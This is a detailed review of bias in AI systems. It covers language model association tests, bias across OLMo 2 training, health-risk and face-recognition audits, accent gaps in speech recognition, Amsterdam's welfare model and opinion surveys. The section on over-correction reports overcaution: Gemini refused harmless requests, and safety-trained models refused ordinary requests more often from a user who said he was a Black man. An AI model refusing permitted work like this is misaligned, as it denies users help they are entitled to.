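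It is much less clear what the word test measures. In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) gave it to 40 Dutch speakers. Straattaal is a Dutch street language that draws on Sranan, Moroccan languages and others. The participants assigned its words, and their standard Dutch equivalents, to names typical of people with or without a migration background. They scored 0.84 on average, and in 100 of 160 rounds they matched every word to the expected name. They seem to have noticed the two categories and sorted the words deliberately, rather than by automatic association. GPT-5.1 scored 0.80 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.87 on a longer list.

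A high score on this test may also reflect accurate knowledge of who uses Straattaal. The forced choice can make a slight preference look large, as in comparisons between job applicants. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) adds that researchers must choose the groups and words in advance, so the test can't reveal a bias they didn't think of. These objections weaken the claim that models have something like unconscious prejudice, but they don't affect the practical finding that a model can pass a direct test and still sort people by stereotype when the task doesn't look like a test of bias.

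### Following bias through training

These tests examine finished models, so they can't show when an association formed. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured bias in more than 780 checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training. It focused on three sizes of OLMo 2, an open model whose developers released checkpoints from every stage.

The researchers used two older tests built from pairs of sentences, such as "Old people can't learn new tricks" and the same sentence about young people. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, adjusted for length. The table shows the 1-billion-parameter model's scores on one of the tests, CrowS-Pairs. Mid-training is a shorter stage between pre-training and post-training.

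| Stage | All pairs | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.1% | 56.9% | 52.6% | 20.7% |
| 7% of pre-training | 58.1% | 63.4% | 58.5% | 43.2% |
| End of pre-training | 59.7% | 64.7% | 59.5% | 43.2% |
| After mid-training | 58.8% | 61.3% | 57.9% | 46.9% |
| After post-training | 59.7% | 65.6% | 56.3% | 44.1% |

Most of the rise in the overall score came in the first 7% of pre-training, while the model was also learning basic English. After that, the score moved by less than two points between the stages shown. Post-training, which included learning from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, left the score where it had been at the end of pre-training.

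The untrained model in the table's first row had learned nothing about religion, yet it scored the stereotyped sentence higher in only 21% of the religion pairs. The sentences must differ in some other way that affects the result, so 50% isn't a reliable mark of neutrality. Changes in the percentage during training are more informative than the percentage itself.

Yahia and colleagues also checked whether the bias followed the training text. For each pair, they counted how often a group word (such as "Italy") appeared within 40 words of the stereotyped term ("lazy") and of its opposite ("diligent"). They compared each count with the number expected by chance, given how common the words are. From training step 2,000 onwards (out of about 1.9 million for OLMo 2), models tended to prefer the stereotype more strongly where the text linked it more closely to the group. This agrees with what Girrbach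 and colleagues found for images.

Another experiment used ten copies of a small model, Pythia, that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the starting values and the order of the data. Their overall scores on CrowS-Pairs were within 4 points of each other. Scores for physical appearance varied by 19 points, but that category has only 72 pairs, so the whole range is a difference of 14 pairs. A developer who compares two models on a small category could mistake random variation for a reduction in bias.

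The researchers then compared 25 models trained on different mixtures of data. Removing the discussion site Reddit from one mixture brought the gender score closer to 50% on both tests, but moved the race scores on the two tests in opposite directions. Keeping only the 10% of documents that a quality filter ranked highest raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one collection of text and lowered it by 1.9 for another. None of these mixtures was designed to balance groups, so the results don't contradict the experiments in which Alabdulmohsin and colleagues balanced them. They suggest that swapping one general web collection for another is a poor way to reduce stereotypes.

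In the last experiment, the researchers added random noise to the model's internal representation of "Italy" in the sentence about Italy, which weakened its preference for "lazy" or "diligent". They then restored the original internal state at one point in the network and measured how much of the preference returned. In three small models, a state taken from the version before post-training restored the preference in the version after it about as well as that version's own state did, and the reverse was also true. Post-training had evidently kept the mechanism that produced the bias. It changed the strength of the preference only modestly, and in no consistent direction. For instance, stereotypes about professions became 14% stronger in OLMo 2 and 9% weaker in Llama 3.2.

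Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective correction has to happen during pre-training. They have strong evidence that an association survives ordinary post-training, but weaker evidence about how a chatbot will behave. The largest model they tested had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems. A model can also give a stereotyped sentence a high probability because people often write it, yet never produce it in a reply to a user. The team also used BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions, but the two smaller OLMo 2 models tended to pick the same answer letter whatever the question, even after post-training. The post-training in this study was also not designed specifically to remove stereotypes.

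### Correcting the association itself

A developer can try to change an association that remains inside the model. Kondapally and colleagues retrained Llama 3.1 to give each dialect tweet the score it had given the standard version. The difference in scores shrank for only half of the 12 traits and grew for several others. The results were even less consistent when the model compared tweets side by side.

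*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* reports more success with steering, which changes a model's internal state while it runs and needs no retraining. The researchers fed each model 7,000 pairs of tweets and averaged the difference between its internal states for the two versions. This gave a direction, in effect a list of numbers, that separates the dialect from standard English. Whenever the model ran, they added a small multiple of this direction at the four layers with the most influence on the choice of dialect. On all six models, steering moved the continuations towards the user's own dialect more than prompting or fine-tuning did, with about twice the improvement of the best alternative. The models' standard English stayed largely fluent.

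That is good evidence against the idea that only pre-training can change this kind of behaviour. But the researchers steered which dialect the model writes, and a model that replies in someone's dialect could still recommend them for worse jobs. Not every user wants the change, either. The paper cites research in which Black users wanted to choose when a model used African American English.

### When a correction goes too far

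In February 2024, people who asked Google's Gemini for pictures of German soldiers in 1943, or of America's founding fathers, got images that included people of colour. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, wrote in a company blog post that Google had tuned the system to show a range of people without allowing for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. He said the model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Showing a range makes sense for a prompt such as "a doctor", which leaves the person's race open. A request for a particular historical group already determines it, so a correction that treats both prompts alike will get one of them wrong.

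In *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025), Angelina Wang, Michelle Phan and colleagues argue that most fairness tests reward a language model for treating groups identically, although some questions call for different treatment. American law, for example, requires men but not women to register for the military draft. Other questions depend on values, such as whether the same insult does more harm to one group than to another. The researchers wrote eight sets of questions, 16,000 in all, and tested ten models on them. Models that did well on existing fairness tests could still do badly on these, and methods meant to reduce bias sometimes made the results worse.

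A standard bias test contains only questions on which two groups should get the same answer, so a model that has learned to ignore groups altogether gets a perfect score. The same model would fail every question on which the groups should get different answers. Leaving out such questions could matter in medicine, for example when a model interprets HbA1c results.

Safety training can also make models more likely to refuse harmless requests that mention a group. Haq and Saldías collected over 24,000 responses from Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models to requests for a one-sentence text. The models refused more often when the user claimed to be a Black man. When the user instead wrote the request in African American English, refusals fell almost to zero, but the answers were more negative in tone, especially on politics and religion. The study used one invented phrasing for each dialect, so the size of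 the effect may not carry over to real speakers. The pattern is still consistent with training that teaches models to respond mainly to explicit words.

Over-correction and ordinary bias can occur in the same kind of task. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested open models as recruiters and varied the wording of the job advertisement. Some models favoured non-White candidates over White ones when the advertisement used inclusive language, but non-White candidates were at a disadvantage when it used language about "cultural fit". If the first kind of advertisement gave non-White candidates a 10-point advantage and the second a 10-point penalty, an employer who averaged the two results would measure no bias.

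## Audits and a field trial of systems in use

Nearly all of those language-model tests used prompts that researchers wrote. An audit instead examines a system that organisations already use on real people, and how much it can explain depends on how much of the system the auditors can see. In the best-known audit of a health algorithm, the auditors had the system's inputs, its scores and the quantity it predicted, so they could trace the bias to its source. Auditors of face and speech recognition usually see only the system's outputs. Amsterdam gave journalists access to its welfare model and tested it on live applications, which left an unusually full record of an attempt to remove bias and its puzzling result.

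### A score that predicted spending

American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use commercial algorithms to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such algorithms score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues audited one of the most widely used algorithms. They had records from a large academic hospital on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured, between 2013 and 2015.

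The algorithm used a year of each patient's insurance claims, without their race, to produce a risk score for the following year. The hospital automatically identified the top 3% for the programme and asked doctors to consider everyone above the 55th percentile. The researchers found that Black and white patients with the same score were not equally ill. At the cut-off for the top 3%, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

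Diagnoses depend partly on how often people see a doctor, and the Black patients made fewer outpatient visits, so a count of diagnoses could understate their illness. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings are less affected by this, and they also showed that Black patients were sicker at equal scores, with higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function.

The reason was the algorithm's label, medical spending, which it predicted about equally well for both races. At the median score, later spending was $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, it was $35,541 and $34,059. A calibration check against spending would have found almost nothing wrong. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, $1,801 less a year was spent on Black patients than on white patients. Black patients had less inpatient surgery and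 specialist care, and more emergency care and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues list several possible causes, including poverty, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients, but their data don't show how much each contributes.

As with the clinic's records, neither more billing data nor recalibration would correct this bias. If a health system spends $2,000 a year per condition on white patients and $1,600 on Black patients, a perfectly accurate prediction of $8,000 in annual spending could be for a white patient with four conditions or a Black patient with five.

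To measure how much this mattered, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They compared the white patient just above the cut-off with the Black patient just below it, swapped the two if the Black patient was sicker, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. That figure measures the disparity, but a better algorithm would probably not reach it, because the swaps relied on illnesses recorded in the year that the score was meant to predict, which no algorithm can know in advance.

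### What a different label achieved

The researchers then trained three models of their own on the hospital's records, using the same method but a different label for each. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
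| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share. The selected group then accounted for 12.1% of costs instead of 16.5%, which is a drawback for anyone trying to control spending. The manufacturer had trained the original algorithm on national data, while the cost model in the first row was trained on the hospital's own patients. Using local records did not raise the Black share, which was lower than the original's 17.7%.

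Doctors reviewed patients before enrolment and could have corrected the scores, but they corrected very little. Among the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. The share would have been 18.3% if patients had been picked at random from those with the same scores, and 29.2% if the programme had enrolled those with the worst predicted health.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national dataset of 3.7 million patients, about 75 times as many as the hospital had, and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost, keeping the same patients, predictors and training process. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

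That is strong evidence that the label caused most of the bias, because only the label changed. It is weaker evidence about patients' welfare. The new index includes health, so some of the improvement on a health measure follows from how the index was built, and nobody had yet tested whether the patients it selected became healthier. The remedy also required records of illness. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues dropped features from synthetic versions of the same records to look for a remedy that a team could use when it has only the proxy.

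### Face classifiers before and after an audit

The case for better data is strongest in face analysis, where the labels are usually right but there are too few faces. *Gender Shades* (2018), an audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, prompted IBM to retrain its classifier. It tested whether products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ correctly identified people's gender in 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The products' error rates were at most 0.8% for light-skinned men and ranged from 20.8% to 34.7% for dark-skinned women.

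After the companies responded, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two companies. The table shows the error rates for dark-skinned women.

| Company | First audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

Microsoft and Face++ closed most of the gap in just over a year. IBM's error rate fell nearly tenfold on the company's own test but only halved on the auditors' photographs. Amazon and Kairos, which had sold similar products over the same period without this kind of public criticism, had error rates close to those found in the first audit. So general progress in the industry had not fixed the problem for everyone, and public pressure on particular companies probably mattered.

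The comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of data alone. IBM said it had retrained on more representative images, but the companies could have changed their models at the same time. They also knew which set of photographs the auditors used, so some of the gain may be limited to photographs of that type.

### False matches by region of birth

Guessing someone's gender is a minor use of the technology. Police and border agencies want to know whether two photographs show the same person. A false match means the system wrongly matches photographs of two different people, and a false non-match means it fails to match two photographs of the same person. The software computes a similarity score for each pair of photographs and declares a match if the score is above a cut-off. Raising the cut-off reduces false matches but increases false non-matches.

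According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, *Gender Shades* prompted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, to measure demographic differences in face recognition. NIST's 2019 report covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers. False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100 or more. They were generally highest for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people born in Eastern Europe.

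Some algorithms developed in China were an exception, with low false match rates for East Asian faces. All the algorithms compared the same kinds of photographs, so the faces alone can't explain why error rates for East Asians differed between algorithms. The most likely explanation is that Chinese developers trained on more East Asian faces. This is an inference, because NIST did not see the companies' training data, but the comparison is about as close to a natural experiment on training data as commercial products are likely to provide.

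NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, updated in March 2025, reports results from comparing high-quality portraits of two different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. This is a demanding test, because a program seldom confuses a young man with an old woman. According to NIST, false matches occur mainly because two faces are anatomically similar, and they occur even with pristine pictures. Better cameras would therefore do little to prevent them. The agency also names under-representation in the training images as a possible cause of demographic differences. The two explanations are compatible, because the similarity a program computes between two faces depends on which differences it was trained to detect.

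False match rates at a single cut-off can differ greatly between groups. Verihubs, a company that sells identity checks, cites a later NIST report in which the same cut-off gave one false match in 25,000 for Polish men aged 35 to 50 and about one in 35 for Nigerian women aged 65 and over, a rate roughly 700 times as high. The groups differ in region, sex and age, so the comparison shows how large the combined effect can be but does not isolate the effect of any one factor.

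Overall accuracy has kept improving. A NIST presentation with results up to 2026 follows the American developer Rank One Computing from 2017 onwards and describes "broad durable gains" in how often the software recognises the same person. Fewer false non-matches help people whom a system would otherwise wrongly reject, but they don't by themselves show that the ratio between groups' false match rates has shrunk. The same presentation lists the use of legacy algorithms as a risk, and British police are an example.

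### The British police search

Police in the United Kingdom can use facial recognition software to compare a picture of a suspect with more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. According to the Home Office's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*, trained operators in every force use the software, and the government commissioned an independent test of it in late 2023. The results are in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025).

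The false positive identification rate is how often a search for someone who is not in the database still returns a match. At one of the lower settings the laboratory tested, the rate was 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. The rate was especially high for Black women.

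The software dated from 2020, and its maker, Cognitec, had since updated it several times. Biometric Update reports that NIST had recorded improvements. So part of the gap that people faced in 2025 came from the software the police had bought and kept. The setting was also a choice. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that forces had successfully pressed to use a version known to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate one produced fewer potential suspects. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before.

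The Home Office responded that it had tested and bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. It planned a further evaluation for early 2026. A much smaller gap would be plausible, given how old the first program was. But a small test can also miss a real difference, so the number of searches matters too. Suppose the true false match rates are 0.1% for one group and 0.4% for another, and testers run 500 searches for each. They should expect an average of about 0.5 false matches in the first group and two in the second, which is too few to reveal the fourfold difference.

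### Speech recognition and accents

Speech recognition can be used to test whether gaps disappear as an industry moves to larger datasets and models. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran 16 prominent systems released between 2021 and 2025 on recordings of many varieties of English. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, as a percentage of the words spoken.

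The researchers drew eight test sets from four collections of recordings that the developers had not used as benchmarks. In each set, they took the accent with the highest average error and subtracted the error for a standard accent, usually mainstream American English. Averaged over the 16 systems, this gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish English against standard southern British English, to 26 points, for Vietnamese English in readings from *The Little Prince*.

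The gap shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. In one of those, the system that did best on Vietnamese English still had an error rate 10 points higher for that accent than for American English. Results for American English stayed good from one system to the next, but a newer system's error rate for a minority accent was sometimes as much as 65 points higher than an earlier one's.

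Metzger and colleagues blame the tests that developers use. Across the technical reports for these systems, only 12 of 61 evaluations used a dataset concerned with accents. A company that adds languages or features will notice if performance gets worse for American English, because it always tests that, but it may not notice the same loss for Vietnamese speakers. Choosing which speakers to test is a framing decision, and a larger training set doesn't change it.

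The study is good evidence that the gaps did not close on their own. It is weaker evidence about the effect of scale, because the 16 systems came from different companies with different aims, and some were built to cover many languages rather than to transcribe English well. Also, with only 16 systems, a rank correlation between release date and gap must be about 0.5 or stronger to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a slow improvement in the other six sets.

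In *Scaling Conformation Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, Roll and Graham tested ten models on more than 300 varieties of English. They found that the relative disparity for people who speak English as a second language worsens as models get larger and better at native speech. Relative disparity can worsen even when recognition improves for everyone. If the error rate falls from 10% to 4% for native speakers and from 20% to 12% for second-language speakers, the gap narrows from 10 points to 8, but the rate for second-language speakers goes from twice the native rate to three times it.

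The size of the problem also depends on what the system does with the speech. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) tested models that reply to spoken questions. The gap in rated helpfulness between the best- and worst-served accents was 0.59 points for one model and only 0.14 for another. The models were almost uniformly polite. When an AI judge picked the best and worst replies from groups, its choices showed no significant difference between any accent and mainstream American English.

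### Amsterdam's first model

Caseworkers in Amsterdam screen every welfare application and can refer doubtful ones to the city's investigators, who can ask for bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures a city adviser gave for the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated.

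The fullest account of the model is the methodology for Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city gave the journalists its code and documents. Privacy law prevented it from sharing individual records, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and sent them the totals.

The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses, and left out gender, nationality and age. It flagged anyone with a score above 0.56. More than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers in ordinary practice flagged only about 7% of people. The city knew the outcome only for people someone had already suspected, which is the same selective labels problem that lenders face.

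Lighthouse Reports published these results for the first model:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

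Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the fourth. Dividing the second row by the third gives the share of each group that was not worth investigating: 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants. The recorded base rates were therefore about 47% and 60%. By Chouldechova's formula, that difference alone would make the false positive rate 1.67 times as high for non-Dutch applicants. The actual ratio was 1.70, so the recorded base rates could account for nearly the whole gap in false positive rates.

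Those base rates may not reflect how often people in each group make mistakes. When the city examined its own caseworkers, it found they were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Suppose 60 of 1,000 applicants in each group have serious errors, and caseworkers catch all of them, but refer 128 Dutch applicants and only 100 non-Dutch ones. In the resulting records, 47% of the Dutch cases and 60% of the non-Dutch cases would have serious errors, although both groups have the same error rate. A model trained on those records would learn to treat features common among non-Dutch applicants as signs of error. Nobody has shown that this happened, but it would explain how caseworkers biased against Dutch applicants could produce a model biased against non-Dutch ones.

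The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it reasoned that unnecessary investigations harm people and that groups should share that burden equally. It rejected the false discovery rate because it considered that measure too closely tied to the model's efficiency. On the chosen measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

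### The reweighting and the pilot

The city's data scientists corrected the model by reweighting its training cases. They gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to others among the cases worth investigating, and did the reverse among the remaining cases.

A standard version of the method weights cases so that both groups have the same base rate. If 500 of 1,000 Western cases and 600 of 1,000 non-Western cases are worth investigating, the overall rate is 55%. Each of the 500 gets a weight of 1.1 and each of the 600 a weight of about 0.92, so both sets count as 550. The cases not worth investigating get weights of 0.9 for Western and 1.125 for non-Western, so both sets count as 450. A feature then no longer helps the model merely by revealing nationality. As with Jiang and Nachum's method, this recovers the truth only if the groups' true rates are equal.

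On the old data, the reweighting nearly eliminated the difference in false positive share between Western and non-Western applicants, and the Pulitzer Center reports that internal tests showed a 20% improvement in accuracy over caseworkers. But the reweighting also widened the gap in the false discovery rate and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined. The bias against men, which the city did not try to correct, remained.

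In *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the city stated that the model assessed applications better than staff did and treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry still included those claims in September 2025, two years after the model went out of use.

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the model. The pilot ran from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, but from April to July according to the Algorithm Register. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than theirs. Its errors now fell on different groups. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones.

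In November 2023 the city ended the project, after spending what it estimated was about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy. Caseworkers resumed the screening, although the city's own analysis had found that they also wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, told the journalists that going back to a biased process was also a decision.

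### Why the bias changed direction

One possible cause is the difference in base rates between the training data and ordinary applications, which easily explains why the model flagged too many people. If half of the training cases but only 7% of ordinary applicants are worth investigating, and the features are otherwise as informative as before, the odds at any score fall by a factor of about 13. An applicant at the cut-off of 0.56 would then have about a 9% chance of being worth investigating, and the cut-off would have to rise to about 0.94 to correspond to the same chance as 0.56 did in training. Recalibration or a higher cut-off would have helped with this, as Lighthouse Reports also points out.

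A change in base rates alone does not explain the new direction of the bias, because it would have put non-Dutch applicants at a disadvantage, and the pilot found the opposite. Suppose the reweighted model wrongly flagged 15% of each group in data where 47% of Dutch and 60% of non-Dutch applicants were worth investigating. Its false positive rates were then 15/53, or 28%, for Dutch applicants and 15/40, or 38%, for non-Dutch ones. At those rates, if 93% of both groups in the pilot were not worth investigating, the model would wrongly flag about 26% of Dutch applicants and 35% of non-Dutch ones.

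That calculation assumes that people with nothing wrong in their applications resemble those in the training data, which may not be true. Everyone in the training data had looked suspicious to somebody, and a model trained only on them can make new kinds of mistakes on unsuspicious applications. These mistakes could affect any group. The applicants of 2023 may also have differed from earlier ones.

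Overcorrection is another plausible explanation for the nationality result, since the city had deliberately pushed the model in that direction, but it doesn't fit the result for sex. After the reweighting, the model was still biased against men on the old data, and it became biased against women only in the pilot. Unless that reversal was chance, something about the new applications or how people judged them must have contributed.

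Chance is hard to rule out with 1,600 applications. Suppose half came from women and the model wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, so that it wrongly flagged women about 22% more often. The 95% confidence interval would range from women being 8% less likely than men to be wrongly flagged to 61% more likely. If the model wrongly flagged twice as many people of each sex, the same 22% difference would be just about statistically significant. The pilot's result for sex is therefore weak to moderate evidence of a real bias, and comparisons between smaller groups would be even less certain.

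The labels could still explain the measured bias. The city acknowledged that "investigation worthy" was open to subjective interpretation, and a false positive is a flagged case that an investigator judged harmless. Suppose the model flags 100 men and 100 women whose applications contain exactly the same errors. If investigators dismiss 45 of the men's cases and 55 of the women's, women will appear 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged, solely because of the investigators' decisions. In the pilot, the model wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often, as caseworkers had done earlier. This could be because staff tended to excuse those groups' mistakes after investigating them, or because those applications really do look worse on paper than they are.

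The published totals can't distinguish between these explanations. A random sample of applications could do so if investigators fully reviewed each one without seeing the model's score or the applicant's nationality, and if two investigators independently judged some of the same cases. The sample would give the true base rates, include people nobody suspected, and measure how subjective the labels were. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing, but the city official in charge of social affairs thought continuing with a biased algorithm would be too hard to justify.

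### Was the trade-off forced?

Lighthouse Reports describes Amsterdam's difficulty as "mathematically guaranteed". Going beyond the theorems, it argues that if the groups' true rates differ, reducing bias in the false positive rate will invariably increase bias in the false discovery rate, in the share of people flagged, or in both.

What is guaranteed follows from counting the wrongly flagged people in two ways:

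share flagged × false discovery rate = share not worth investigating × false positive rate

If two groups have different base rates, the first factor on the right differs between them. The groups can therefore match on any two of the other three quantities, but not on all three unless the model never flags anyone wrongly. Chouldechova's result has the same form, with the false negative rate in place of the share flagged. Both results rule out perfect equality on every measure, but they don't imply that reducing the gap on one measure must widen it on another.

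The table gives a counterexample with two groups of 1,000 people, whose base rates are 40% and 60%. The last column shows group 2 after the team finds a feature that clears 60 people the model had wrongly flagged.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 before | Group 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 420 | 420 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 180 | 120 |
| Share flagged | 40% | 60% | 54% |
| False positive rate | 17% | 45% | 30% |
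| False discovery rate | 25% | 30% | 22% |

Group 2 moves closer to group 1 on all three measures, although the base rates have not changed. The gap in the share wrongly flagged, the measure Amsterdam chose, also shrinks from 8 points to 2.

The claim is closer to the truth for the kind of correction Amsterdam made. Its first model already had a lower false discovery rate for non-Dutch applicants than for Dutch ones. Reweighting in effect raised the amount of evidence needed to flag non-Dutch applicants. That reduces the number of wrong flags, but it also tends to make each remaining flag more reliable, which lowers their false discovery rate even further below the Dutch rate. Avoiding the trade-off would have required more informative features or more accurate labels, but the reweighted model used the same 15 features and the same past investigations as the first.

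## Surveys and disputes about whom the data should represent

Amsterdam's investigators could, with enough care, have established which welfare applications contained errors. But investigation cannot settle many of the questions people ask a chatbot, such as whether abortion is wrong or how to cope with a death. People disagree about the answers, so before collecting better data, a developer has to decide whose answers to include.

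### Models compared with opinion polls

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, asked nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research polls. They recorded the probability each model gave each answer and compared these probabilities with the answers of the American public and of 60 groups within it. Their score is 1 for a perfect match and falls as the model's answers get further from people's answers. If everyone in a group picks the first of four options, ranging from "a great deal" to "not at all", a model that always picks the second scores 0.67 and one that always picks the last scores 0.

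Each of the 60 groups was closer to the public as a whole than any model was. Models trained only on web text came closest to people with moderate views and lower incomes. OpenAI's models trained with human feedback came closer to liberal, educated and wealthy people, which fits what OpenAI had published about its raters. Almost none of those raters were over 65, and all nine models matched that age group poorly.

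The table compares two of OpenAI's models.

| | davinci (web text only) | text-davinci-003 (with human feedback) |
|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderates | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberals | 0.774 | 0.721 |

The newer model matched all three groups less closely, though the difference was smallest for liberals. One reason is that it usually gave more than 99% probability to a single answer, whereas people within any group disagree. Suppose 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the public choose the four answers. A model that always gives the most popular answer scores 0.67, but one that picks at random scores 0.83. A model that has learned nothing about public opinion can therefore score highly, and Santurkar and colleagues warn developers against simply trying to maximise the score.

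*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared the answers of ten commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with those of 50,116 people in 30 countries who took the European Social Survey. On average, the models' answers were closest to Swedes' and furthest from Bulgarians'. The difference was 0.09, or nearly half a step per question on a five-point scale. The widest gap between social groups was 0.05, between Protestants on one side and Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians on the other. The models also matched richer and better-educated people more closely.

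Differences in wealth or education between countries don't explain the national gaps, which barely changed when the researchers reweighted each country's sample to the same social mix. A set of raters balanced by age and education could therefore still represent some countries poorly. How much country matters also depends on the questions. Across all the questions, a person's country was at least as good as 15 social characteristics combined at predicting how closely the models matched that person's answers. On 21 questions about abstract personal values, country mattered much less for most models.

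A model can also score well on this test by answering cautiously, because the middle of the scale is never very far from anyone's answer. The two models with the highest overall scores, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, tended to choose the middle.

Researchers also ask models to answer as particular people would, hoping to replace expensive surveys. In *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) had nine older open models answer World Values Survey questions as people of a given country, age, income and so on. The models imitated people in richer countries more accurately. The model with the highest average accuracy across the 59 countries varied more in accuracy between countries than several others did. Extra training in particular languages made the models more accurate for speakers of those languages, but the improvement was larger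 for some languages than for others.

### Who rates the answers, and what they can choose

Developers use people's ratings to shape a model in post-training, so its behavior depends partly on who the raters are. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to 21 models and rate the replies. A Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than overall, and a Mistral model ranked seven places higher among those in Africa.

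The researchers then simulated letting different panels choose one model for everybody. Compared with representative panels, panels of 100 white Americans tended to choose models that the public as a whole rated higher but that left non-white people worse off. American participants chose even the most popular model only 45% of the time when they saw it beside three others.

People's preferences among AI models can vary more with age than with ethnicity or politics. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, collected comparisons of 28 models from 23,404 people in the United States and Britain. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came second among British adults under 35 and tenth among those aged 55 and over.

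Even a perfect panel can only choose among the answers it is shown. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each of 20 everyday requests, participants chose among replies that expressed different values. For example, if someone writes that they are struggling with a loss, one reply might appeal to their faith and another might say that healing takes time. People's choices varied widely within every country. But when 21 models wrote replies in English, nearly all leaned towards secular values and individual self-expression, and they matched only 41% of people's preferences.

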